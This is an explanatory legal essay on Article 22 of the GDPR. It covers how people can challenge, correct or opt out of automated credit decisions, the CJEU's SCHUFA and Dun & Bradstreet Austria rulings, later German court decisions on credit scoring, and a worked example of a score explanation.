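# Challenging, correcting and opting out of automated decisions, and what Article 22 of the GDPR requires

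## What Article 22 says, and four ways to resist an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the decisions about people that an organisation may fully automate. The GDPR is the European Union's general law on personal data (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). In a typical case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan online, software estimates how likely she is to repay, and the bank refuses her within seconds without any employee reading what she submitted. She may want a person to review her application, suspect that the bank has the wrong figure for her income, or not want software to judge her next application. A different rule covers each of these concerns, and some rules give her stronger rights than others.

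### The four paragraphs of Article 22

The GDPR calls the applicant the "data subject", the person whose data an organisation processes. The bank is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 22(1) gives the data subject a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Lawyers disputed for years whether these words ban such decisions or only let her refuse them.

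Article 22(2) contains three exceptions. A bank may let software decide alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, when EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or when the applicant has given explicit consent. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law might authorise.

Lenders will usually rely on the contract exception, whose scope is open to argument. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that then brought together the EU's national data protection regulators, set a strict test in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Under that test, automation is not "necessary" if another effective and less intrusive method exists. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may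 need software to make a shortlist. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, an overview by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, asks instead whether the contract requires the decision, even if staff could make it by hand. A bank with a few hundred loan applications a month would probably fail the regulators' test but would pass Helbing's, since no bank can lend without first deciding whether to lend.

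According to Helbing, an applicant must consent specifically to full automation, and her consent is not freely given if she has to accept an automated decision to get the service. A bank that relies on consent therefore needs, in effect, to offer a human decision to people who decline automation.

When a bank relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives her at least the right to obtain human intervention, put her own point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not mention decisions that rest on an authorising law. However, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment on credit scoring by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), requires such a law to provide at least the same three rights.

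Article 22(4) restricts the use of sensitive data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, a controller may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The controller must also have suitable safeguards in place. A bank could not, for instance, use an applicant's medical history in a solely automated decision merely because she had asked for a contract.

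The idea behind Article 22 is almost forty years older than the GDPR. The French data protection law of 1978 (final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés*, 1977) barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. It also barred authorities and companies from using such a profile as the only basis for a decision. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a qualified version of these rules to all member states. In *Minding the machine*, an early legal analysis, Lee Bygrave counted Article 15 among the directive's most innovative provisions and among the hardest to interpret.

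### When Article 22 applies

According to the CJEU, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, software alone made it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. If any of these conditions is missing, the applicant does not have the rights in Article 22(3), but she keeps the GDPR's general rights, such as access to her data.

The GDPR does not define *decision*, and the court reads the word broadly. The automatic refusal of a loan application is a decision, and a credit score that a separate company calculates and passes to the bank can be one too. Helbing would exclude a door lock that compares a fingerprint with a stored print, because it identifies a person without evaluating anything about her. Helbing would also exclude decisions that give people everything they asked for, so an applicant who gets her loan in full would have no claim under Article 22.

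Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, a condition the Article 29 Working Party illustrates with two versions of the same online loan. If an algorithm decides and the system sends out the result with no meaningful human assessment beforehand, the decision is solely automated. If an employee receives a profile from the software and then decides whether to lend, it is not. But the decision still counts as solely automated if the employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result. Courts have repeatedly had to consider how much review is enough.

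*Legal or similarly significant effects.* A decision has legal effects when it changes a person's rights or status, as when an authority denies housing benefit or a company cancels a contract. Similarly significant effects are harder to define. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example, which covers most loan applicants. The regulators say that an advertisement for a mainstream fashion shop, aimed at women in Brussels between 25 and 35, normally has no such effect, but that the same technique could if a lender used it to push high-interest loans on people already in financial difficulty.

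Recruitment shows that the threshold is still unsettled. The regulators' shortlist example makes sense only if screening out job applicants by machine counts as a significant decision, since otherwise the employer would need no exception. Helbing disagrees, arguing that preselection generally only prepares a later human choice and is not significant enough. That is hard to accept from the position of an applicant whom the software removes, because no human later considers her.

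These conditions let the bank lawfully avoid Article 22 by having a competent employee examine each application before a refusal goes out. The applicant then has no right under Article 22(3) to a second human assessment after the decision.

For consumer loans, a newer law narrows this gap. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) applies wherever a creditworthiness check "involves" automated processing of personal data, so the applicant has rights even if a human takes part in the process. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, state her view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her without delay and, if the refusal was based on automated processing, inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the result. The directive also bars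 the use of sensitive data in the assessment. The European Union set 20 November 2026 as the date for national rules under the directive to apply, so these rights are only weeks old.

### Stop button, opt-out, challenge and correction

People who object to automated decisions often ask for "a way out", and the phrase can mean at least four things.

| Mechanism | Who can use it | When it acts | What it changes |
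|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Usually the staff who run or supervise a system; sometimes the person affected | While the system runs, or after a decision but before its effects are final | Halts the system or suspends the effect of a decision |
| Opt-out | The person affected, without having to show an error | Before the decision | Keeps the machine from deciding about her |
| Challenge | The person affected by a particular decision, with reasons or evidence | After the decision | Can replace that decision, though the reviewer may also confirm it |
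| Correction | The person whose data or profile is wrong | Before or after the decision | Changes the record or the inference; an earlier decision stands until someone retakes it |

Article 22 does not let a person stop automated processing on demand. The closest the GDPR comes is the separate right to object in Article 21. If a person objects to profiling on grounds relating to her own situation, the controller must interrupt it unless it can demonstrate compelling reasons to continue. The Article 29 Working Party stresses that the burden of proof lies with the controller. The right to object covers only processing based on a public task or on the controller's "legitimate interests", so it does not apply when a bank processes an application in order to conclude a contract.

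For direct marketing, by contrast, Article 21 of the GDPR gives everyone a true opt-out. A person can object without giving a reason, and the company must then stop using her data for that purpose. She can also object by automated means, for example through a browser signal.

Britain once had a comparable opt-out from automated decisions. The statute that put the 1995 Directive into effect there, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, let anyone send an organisation a written notice at any time barring it from making significant decisions about them by automatic means alone. People who had not sent a notice were entitled to be told that such a decision had been made. To opt out, people had to know about the rule and write to each organisation separately.

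Under Article 22, only the consent exception gives the applicant a comparable choice. She can decline, or she can consent and later withdraw, and Article 7 of the GDPR requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal applies only to the future, so it does not cancel a refusal the bank has already issued, although Helbing would treat the withdrawal as a challenge to that refusal and give her a human review. If the bank relies on a contract or an authorising law, she has no general right to choose a human decision-maker in advance.

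In those cases she can still challenge the decision, which the GDPR calls "contesting" it. She can demand that a person with the authority to change the outcome seriously reconsider her case, including anything new she submits. If the reviewer examines the file properly and reaches the same conclusion, the refusal of the loan stands.

Correction, which the GDPR calls "rectification", applies to the material behind a decision. According to the Article 29 Working Party, this includes both the data that went into a profile and the resulting score. Wrong facts are easy to challenge, but a prediction can be unwelcome without being false. In the Working Party's example, a surgery's computer places a patient in a high-risk group for heart disease. She may never fall ill, but it can still be statistically correct that she belongs to that group. She can, however, add a supplementary statement based,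 for example, on a more thorough examination.

The loan applicant may well need both correction and challenge. If the bank recorded her income as €1,400 a month when she earns €4,100, correcting the figure fixes her file, but she still has to ask the bank to decide again. If every figure is right, there is nothing to correct, and she has to dispute the bank's judgement.

### Friction

Whether she does any of this depends partly on friction, meaning the time, effort, knowledge, money and stress involved in using a right. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014), the standard analysis, comes from research on public services and divides the costs of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. The same division fits a refused loan. The applicant has to find out that software made the decision and that she may contest it, which is a learning cost.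 Filling in the form and finding her payslips are compliance costs. The psychological costs are the stress of the process, the embarrassment of explaining her finances to a stranger and the feeling of having little control.

The effort of finding out what the law offers can be enough to keep people from claiming it. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 43% of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a large American benefit for low-paid workers, did not know of it, and 33% wrongly thought that they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax authority produced a 41% jump in take-up among people who had not claimed at first. The gain from a tax credit is often more certain than the gain from having a loan decision reviewed, so one would guess that a small obstacle is more likely to deter a loan applicant from seeking a review.

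Moynihan and colleagues also use behavioural economics to explain why steps that look trivial to an administrator can have dramatic effects. People give too much weight to effort now compared with benefits later, and they tend to stay with the default. If people must opt out of automated decisions by requesting a human one, many will therefore stay with the automated decision without having preferred it.

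Some friction is useful. A bank that checks a caller's identity before discussing her file protects her from impostors. In *Sludge Audits* (2020), Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean only friction that is excessive or unjustified. His examples include a television subscription that takes one click to start but a telephone call, a long wait and a series of questions to cancel. Cooling-off periods and prompts that ask whether someone really wants to waive a legal right also slow people down, but Sunstein considers them helpful. He excludes fees from sludge, although friction in the broad sense includes them. Researchers use other terms too, and *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!*, by Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan, compares four rival concepts. Anyone can count the steps in a complaint form, but a refused applicant who calls them sludge must also judge that they are excessive or unjustified.

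Article 12 of the GDPR addresses friction in general terms by requiring controllers to facilitate the use of these rights, respond within a month as a rule, and normally charge nothing. The Article 29 Working Party goes further and tells controllers to provide "a simple way" to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest a decision. That advice is not binding, and it concerns only challenges to a decision, so a bank could follow it fully without offering an opt-out.

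Rules of proof can also make it easier to get data corrected. Under the text of the 1978 French law that the Sénat adopted, an organisation that disputed a correction generally had to prove that its data were right, unless the person had supplied or approved them. If she obtained the correction, the organisation also had to refund the fee she had paid for a copy of her file.

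## The SCHUFA case and whether Article 22 is a ban or an opt-out

On 7 December 2023, in a case about a German credit score, the CJEU settled whether Article 22(1) bans solely automated decisions or only lets people refuse them. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret the article.

### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA is a private company that tells German banks and other businesses how creditworthy a consumer is. Its score, calculated without human involvement, is a statistical forecast of how likely someone is to repay a loan or meet other payment commitments. SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they have. It then raises or lowers this basic score to suit the business customer's industry and the type of deal, as LG Bayreuth (2025), a Bavarian regional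 court, described the process in a later case.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data and erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

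In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection before the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw that if only the bank had made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, OQ could not get the extra information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions from either company. SCHUFA would not have to provide it, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. In October 2021 the judges asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The CJEU answered five years after OQ's complaint, and by then SCHUFA said that it had already erased the disputed score.

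### Why the score was the decision

The CJEU applied the three conditions of Article 22(1) to the calculation of the score, although SCHUFA wanted it to look only at the loan refusal. The court read "decision" broadly, partly because of recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described it as automated in its question to the CJEU.

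The condition of a legal or similarly significant effect was harder to establish, since a score has no effect until somebody uses it. The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The court concluded that the score therefore significantly affects the consumer.

The court also reasoned that if the score counted as mere preparation, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 altogether, even though it calculated the score automatically and the score largely determined the outcome. Companies could then avoid the article by having one firm calculate the score and another formally make the decision.

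When a bank has an employee sign every refusal, her involvement may keep the bank's own decision outside Article 22, but SCHUFA still produced the score automatically. If she turns down nearly everyone with a low score, SCHUFA has made a solely automated decision, even though a person wrote the refusal.

The reasoning also makes SCHUFA answerable for lenders' conduct, which it does not control. If SCHUFA sends the same score to two lenders, one may almost always follow it while the other treats it as a minor factor beside income and savings. Under the court's test, SCHUFA has made a decision in the first case but not in the second. It is also unclear how much influence is enough. One passage of the judgment describes the score as playing a "determining role", but the court's formal answer requires only that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

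### A prohibition that nobody has to invoke

The CJEU held that Article 22(1) lays down a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if the person affected never invokes it. The Wiesbaden judges had not asked whether Article 22(1) was a ban, and the court addressed the point in one short paragraph. It found support in recital 71, which lists the circumstances in which solely automated decisions "should be allowed", a list that would make little sense if they were allowed by default. The court also relied on the recital for the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people against the particular risks of automated evaluation, including discrimination.

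The formal answer at the end of the judgment does not mention the prohibition. But the court relied on the prohibition again when it explained that SCHUFA would automatically be breaking the law if no exception covered its scoring, so the paragraph is hard to dismiss as an aside.

That short paragraph left most of the older arguments unanswered. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) had compared them a year earlier in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. Most scholars favoured a ban, as did one Austrian and two Dutch courts, though the courts did not explain their reasoning. Thouvenin and colleagues took the minority view that Article 22 is an opt-out, so companies may automate decisions but must be able to decide without the software whenever someone requests it and no exception applies.

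Their simplest argument is that Article 22(1) uses the word "right", as do the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions in their own languages. They did not give this argument much weight, because the GDPR contains so many drafting errors, and it carries even less after the judgment. A right can apply without anyone invoking it. For example, a tenant may have a right not to lose her home without a court order, and a landlord who changes the locks violates that right even if she has never mentioned it.

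Like its wording, Article 22's placement suggests an opt-out rather than a ban. It is in the chapter on the rights of the data subject, whereas a ban would have fitted better among the general principles, next to the ban on processing sensitive data. The Article 29 Working Party had argued that the same chapter also contains duties of the controller. Thouvenin and colleagues answered that those duties, such as informing people about processing, exist to support the data subject's rights in that chapter. Both arguments are reasonable, but an article's location is weak evidence for either reading.

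A better argument for reading Article 22 as an opt-out comes from the duty to inform. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR oblige a controller to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". It would be odd to make a company announce decisions it may not make, and Thouvenin and colleagues argue that if the drafters had meant only the permitted decisions, they would have referred to the exceptions in Article 22(2). The CJEU treats these duties as additional requirements for automated decisions, which works well enough if the reference to Article 22(1) is read as describing the type of decision. On that reading the drafting is still odd, but it no longer supports the view that people must invoke the right.

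The best argument for reading Article 22 as a ban is its exception for explicit consent. If Article 22(1) applied only when people invoked it, anyone content with an automated decision could keep quiet, and the exception would be unnecessary. Even Thouvenin and colleagues call this argument powerful, and they have no real answer to it.

The rule on sensitive data in Article 22(4) also supports reading Article 22 as a ban. The rule restricts only decisions that fall under an exception. Without a general ban, Article 22 would limit the use of health data by an insurer that can rely on its contract with the applicant, but would not limit an insurer with no exception until somebody objected. It is hard to see why a legislature would want that.

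Other arguments from the text are less decisive. Those who read Article 22 as a ban say that a right to object to automated decisions would belong in Article 21, which already covers the right to object and requires controllers to tell people about it explicitly. They also cite the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement, whose Article 11 plainly prohibits such decisions, and argue that the two laws should agree. Thouvenin and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the directive, arguing that it shows the drafters knew how to write a ban and chose other words for the GDPR.

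The drafting history is just as ambiguous. The European Parliament wanted a "right to object" to profiling, but the final version dropped the verb "object", which might suggest that the drafters had moved to a ban. Yet the final text resembles Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, which lawmakers had framed as a right. National parliaments also disagreed about what that article meant. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland implemented it as a ban, the United Kingdom as a right to object, and Italy as a combination of the two.

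Thouvenin and colleagues' most interesting arguments against a ban concern the purpose of Article 22. They argue that a ban does not guarantee better decisions, because software often decides better than people, who tire and rely on rules of thumb. Human decision-makers also discriminate, and anti-discrimination law already applies to both human and automated decisions. They answer the concern about dignity by arguing that people have more control if they can choose between a human and a machine than if the law chooses for them. CIPL (2017), a company-funded think tank, had likewise argued that a right individuals can invoke protects them while leaving room for useful data processing.

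These points still hold after the judgment as criticism of the legislature. Some applicants would quite possibly do better with the software. But the argument from dignity assumes that people know about the choice and will make it, and an applicant who does not know that software refused her cannot choose a human instead. The finding that many Americans had never heard of a tax credit they qualified for is a reason to doubt that assumption.

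Thouvenin and colleagues relied most on the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. They reasoned that since the Act would permit nearly all uses of AI, the GDPR could hardly forbid automated decisions in general. This seems the weakest of their main arguments, because a law that allows a company to sell or run a system does not settle what the company may do to a particular person with it.

### What the ban does for people who do nothing

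Suppose that a lender, without an exception to rely on, lets software decide 10,000 applications a year, and that 100 of the applicants know the rule and object. If Article 22(1) were a right that people had to invoke, the lender would have to arrange human decisions for only those 100. Under the ban, all 10,000 decisions are unlawful, which is far better for the 9,900 applicants who did not object. The lender has to show that an exception applies, and a data protection authority can act without a complaint and fine the lender even if the software harmed no one.

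The ban does not cover decisions that fall under an exception. In those cases, Article 22(3) lets the applicant challenge the software's refusal afterwards, but it does not let her insist that a human make the decision in the first place.

She would have been no better off if Article 22 were the right that Thouvenin and colleagues defend. That right has the same three exceptions, so a bank that needed the decision for a contract could still have refused her request for a human decision-maker. Neither reading gives people a general opt-out from automated decisions. The text that the CJEU interpreted requires organisations not to make such decisions unless an exception applies, and to offer a review if one does. Lawmakers in London and Brussels have since begun rewriting that text.

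### The loan under each exception

Under the contract exception, the applicant can only challenge a refusal after it happens. A credit agency complicates this, because she is seeking a contract with the bank, not with SCHUFA. The exception refers to a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", so SCHUFA could argue that the bank's contract covers the score as well. The CJEU did not decide this point because the Wiesbaden judges had asked only about an authorising law.

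The applicant may also need to challenge the decision with both SCHUFA and the bank, because only SCHUFA can check and change the score and only the bank can grant the loan. Going to the bank is probably quicker, since an employee with real authority could approve the loan despite a low score.

Consent gives her much more control because she can withdraw it at any time, and Article 7(3) of the GDPR requires the bank to tell her this before she consents. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting, so a bank that let her agree by ticking a box on a website cannot require a signed letter to withdraw. This is a full opt-out because she does not have to give a reason or find an error.

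Withdrawing consent is of limited use because it does not undo an earlier refusal of the loan, and software may answer within seconds. To keep the software from deciding on this loan, the applicant has to refuse consent before submitting the form or withdraw it before the answer arrives. The bank also chooses which exception to rely on, and a bank that finds withdrawals inconvenient will prefer the contract exception.

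Under the third exception, a person's protection depends largely on the authorising law. The CJEU requires that law to include at least the three safeguards, and a national parliament may add more. Germany's tax code contains something close to an opt-out. Where software alone would assess a tax return, the form must have a field in which the taxpayer can enter anything she thinks an official should look at. If she fills it in, that matter goes to an official, and she does not have to prove that the software would get it wrong.

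Germany has used the third exception to permit more automation in credit scoring. Section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act, as in force when OQ applied, required a scientifically recognised method and relevant data. It allowed scores to draw on addresses if they also used other data and the person had been notified. But it governed only the use of a score, and the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it could authorise SCHUFA to calculate one. The CJEU left that question to them. If section 31 did not validly authorise the scoring, and neither a contract nor consent covered it, SCHUFA had no lawful way to produce scores on which banks relied so heavily.

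The legislature took more than two years to respond. A 2024 bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, would have replaced section 31 with a new section 37a, but it did not become law. Parliament passed a later version on 17 April 2026, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026), and the section took effect on 20 November. Scores may no longer use age, sex, name, account movements or address data, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026). The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had supported the aim of legal certainty but thought the draft failed to achieve it, and objected to the blanket ban on address data.

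A week after section 37a took effect, Germany's data protection authorities explained its scope. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the section is only an exception to the ban in Article 22. A company that relies on it still needs one of the general legal grounds that the GDPR requires for any use of personal data. National law could not go further, because the CJEU does not let member states change those grounds.

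The authorities add that the contract and consent exceptions also remain open, so a lender that relies on the loan applicant's contract is not directly bound by the new list of forbidden data. To narrow this gap, the Datenschutzkonferenz tells such a lender to take the list into account when judging whether it needs the data. A lender that used her address might still argue that the contract made it necessary, and nobody yet knows how a court would rule.

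### Objecting to the score

The right to object in Article 21 does not apply when a bank processes data to conclude a contract, but it may apply to the credit agency that scores the applicant. People can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the Munich appeal court (OLG München) took the view that the legitimate interests of credit agencies and lenders regularly justify scoring.

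In her objection, the applicant might explain that her unpaid bills date from a separation in which her former husband ran up debts in her name. SCHUFA must then stop using her data unless it can show overriding grounds or needs the data for legal claims. Under Article 18, she can also demand that SCHUFA restrict its use of the data while it considers whose interests prevail. This temporary restriction comes closer than anything in Article 22 to letting her stop the processing herself.

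In a companion case decided on the same day as OQ's, the CJEU confirmed that people can object to SCHUFA's use of their data. SCHUFA had copied records from a public register about people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. Even if SCHUFA may lawfully hold such a copy while the entry is still public, the people concerned can object and have it erased unless SCHUFA demonstrates overriding legitimate grounds, as SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* reports.

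However, an objection does not get her a human decision on the loan. If it succeeds, the bank receives a different score or none, and a bank that relies on scores may well refuse an applicant who has none. The right is most useful to someone who wants a particular old record left out of the calculation, and does little for someone who does not want to be assessed by software.

### How simple the route must be

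Article 12 of the GDPR requires controllers to facilitate the use of rights under Articles 15 to 22 and sets rules for handling requests. Controllers must inform people in clear and plain language. They normally have one month to respond to a request. They may take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but must explain the delay within the first month. A controller that decides not to act on a request must, within the same month, give its reasons and tell the person that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

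A controller may charge a reasonable fee for a request, or refuse it, only if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because someone keeps repeating it. It may ask for further proof of identity only when it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. A bank would have trouble justifying a demand for a certified copy of a passport from a customer who is already logged in to her account.

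How Article 12 applies depends on whether Article 22(1) is a right people must invoke or a ban. PANELFIT's guidelines, *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, explain that if Article 22(1) were a right to invoke, people would exercise it under Article 12. Under a ban, people have nothing to request, so Article 12's duty to make rights easy to exercise applies mainly to the review that follows an automated decision.

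For that review, the Article 29 Working Party suggests giving people a link to an appeals process with the decision, along with agreed timescales and a named contact. PANELFIT quotes a similar recommendation that a web page announcing a result should include a link or clear information for reaching a member of staff who can intervene. A refused applicant could then start a challenge without first searching for a complaints department.

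These are recommendations, and a bank could meet the binding minimum less conveniently, for example with an email address in its privacy notice, though it would have to explain how that makes the right easier to use. Article 12 does not require a button or a telephone line, and it does not suspend the refusal while the bank considers the challenge. A bank can refuse an applicant within seconds and answer her challenge four weeks later, by which time she may have lost the flat or car she needed the money for.

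### Proving that the score decided

The CJEU made the ban depend on how strongly a lender relies on the score, which applicants can rarely see. German courts soon disagreed about what applicants have to prove. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to explain the inputs and weights behind a claimant's score. Two months later, a Nuremberg appeal court, OLG Nürnberg (2025), considered the claim of a man who wanted at least €5,000 in damages, an explanation of the calculation and an order against the use of certain characteristics. A lower court had dismissed his claim.

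In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Nuremberg judges held that a score is a decision only if the lender's choice depends decisively on it, and that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. In July 2025 OLG München likewise refused to prohibit scoring where the claimant had not pointed to any decision that rested decisively on his score. Another Bavarian ruling, *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), dealt with scores that SCHUFA had calculated but not passed on. The judges reasoned that such a score affects no one, so Article 22 gives no right to stop SCHUFA from producing it.

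These rulings follow the CJEU's logic, since a score can't cause a loan refusal if no lender uses it. But they make it hard for the applicant to prove her case, because the evidence she needs is in the bank's files and the bank has little reason to disclose that it refuses everyone below a certain score.

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), eased the problem on 21 October 2026 when it decided four parallel cases in which consumers wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. SCHUFA had already sent them tables showing their scores from the previous twelve months, the estimated probability that they would pay, and the types of data involved (Schebitz 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*).

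*SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that a consumer now needs to show only that a company received her score and made an unfavourable decision at about the same time, and that the court will then presume the score was decisive. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares this to lightning and thunder, because nobody has to prove the connection when one directly follows the other. The woman whose bank refuses her within seconds of receiving her score should easily meet this test.

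The BGH also overturned the approach of the appeal court in Dresden, which had required SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted its criteria almost regardless of the circumstances. Someone who has not yet suffered a concrete disadvantage has no claim to the deeper explanation. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to control one's own data into a way of limiting damage after it has happened.

Her criticism has some merit, because it points to a tension with reading Article 22 as a ban. The CJEU protects people who never invoke the article, yet a private person who wants to find out whether SCHUFA is breaking it must first lose a contract. A data protection authority doesn't have to wait for that, and OQ began by complaining to one. But the Hessian commissioner turned OQ down, and she had to go to court to get any further.

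The four cases have gone back to the court in Dresden, which must establish whether each claimant lost a contract after SCHUFA passed on a score. If so, Hesse reports, SCHUFA's 2023 answers were inadequate, and the court will have to decide how much more SCHUFA must reveal.

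## A refused phone contract in Austria, and the rights to explanation and correction

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as unable to pay. The customer, identified in court papers as CK, spent years trying to find out why she had received that rating. Her case led to the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which gives people in her position a right to an explanation that they can use to challenge the result.

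### CK's attempt to learn why

Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, carried out the credit check. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", the phrase Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR uses for automated decisions. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK and gave the company two weeks to provide the information or explain properly why it could not.

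The company provided nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but in January 2020 the city refused because it thought the company had done enough. According to Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the administrative court that heard her next appeal, the city had no power to reconsider a final judgment. The court could fine the company for every day of delay, but first it had to specify exactly what the company must provide, which the 2019 ruling had not done.

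The judges also noticed that the company's information showed a particularly high credit rating for CK, although the operator had turned her down on the ground that she could not afford €10 a month. They thought it highly likely that the information was untrue.

They appointed a university professor to work out what she would need in order to follow the calculation. In his report of February 2022, he asked for the data the company had used, the formula, the number it had assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts received the same number. To prove this was accurate, the company would also have to list at least 100 other people's scores from around the same time and document how it had calculated all of them, or at least 25 if the court chose which. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the company's computer systems.

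The judges then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU waited for its SCHUFA judgment before taking up the case and answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won a final ruling.

### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU requires the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. Because the explanation must cover what the company actually did, a general description of how credit scoring works is not enough. The company must also explain why the favourable result it reported to CK differed from the one behind the refusal.

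The court derived this from the purpose of the information. Article 22(3) lets a person state her view and contest an automated decision, and the court reasoned that these rights cannot fully protect her unless she understands the reasons for the decision before she contests it. It therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", which lawyers had argued about for years. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) recounts that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi maintained in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right, because the drafters had mentioned an explanation only in recital 71, not in the binding text. The court avoided that objection by finding the right in Article 15, which is binding, and using the recital to interpret it. The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation.

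A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not by itself satisfy Article 15, because most people could not use either. A customer who receives a page of coefficients still does not know whether an old debt or a recent move led to the refusal. But the company cannot use complexity as an excuse for saying little. "Equal weighting" is inadequate because CK cannot tell from it how her data produced a low score, so she has nothing to dispute.

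Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) had asked for more in his advisory opinion to the court, also called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He wanted companies to describe their method, their criteria and the weight of each criterion in enough detail for the person to verify that these led to the result. The CJEU's formal answer does not mention verification. The court said only that people can check their own data through the general right of access.

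This seems to be the weakest part of the judgment. CK may fully understand the explanation she receives and still be unable to tell whether it is true, which was her problem with the high rating. The professor's comparison cases would have helped, but they involved other people's data. Richard de la Tour suggested anonymised examples, which would reveal less, but he meant them to help people understand the explanation, and the company would still choose them.

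### A worked example

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. A hypothetical score illustrates this.

Suppose a phone operator accepts customers who score at least 70. The credit agency starts everyone at 40 points. It adds 30 points for no unpaid bills in the past three years, 10 for one, and none for more. Living at the same address for over three years adds 15 points, one to three years adds 5, and less than a year adds none. A bank account held for over five years adds 12 points, and a newer one adds fewer. The applicant has one unpaid bill, moved eight months ago and has had her account for six years. She scores 40 + 10 + 0 + 12 = 62, and the operator refuses her.

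| What the agency recorded | Points | If the record had been different | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unpaid bill of €85 | 10 | No unpaid bill | 82 | Accepted |
| Eight months at her address | 0 | One to three years | 67 | Refused |
| Eight months at her address | 0 | More than three years | 77 | Accepted |
| Bank account held for six years | 12 | Already the maximum | 62 | Refused |

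The agency could explain most of this in a short letter, telling her that she scored 62 when the operator required 70, and that an unpaid €85 electricity bill lowered her score by 20 points. Without the bill, she would have scored 82 and got the contract. The agency could also tell her that her recent move lowered her score by up to 15 points. She can then have the bill entry corrected if she has never been a customer of that electricity company. If she moved because her landlord sold the flat, she can argue that the move is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills.

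If the agency instead told her only that it had "considered payment history and residential stability", that would be true but useless, because she would not know which of the two made the difference. The professor in Vienna wanted something similar to the table. For each fact about CK, the company would have to state the point at which a small change would have produced a higher or lower number.

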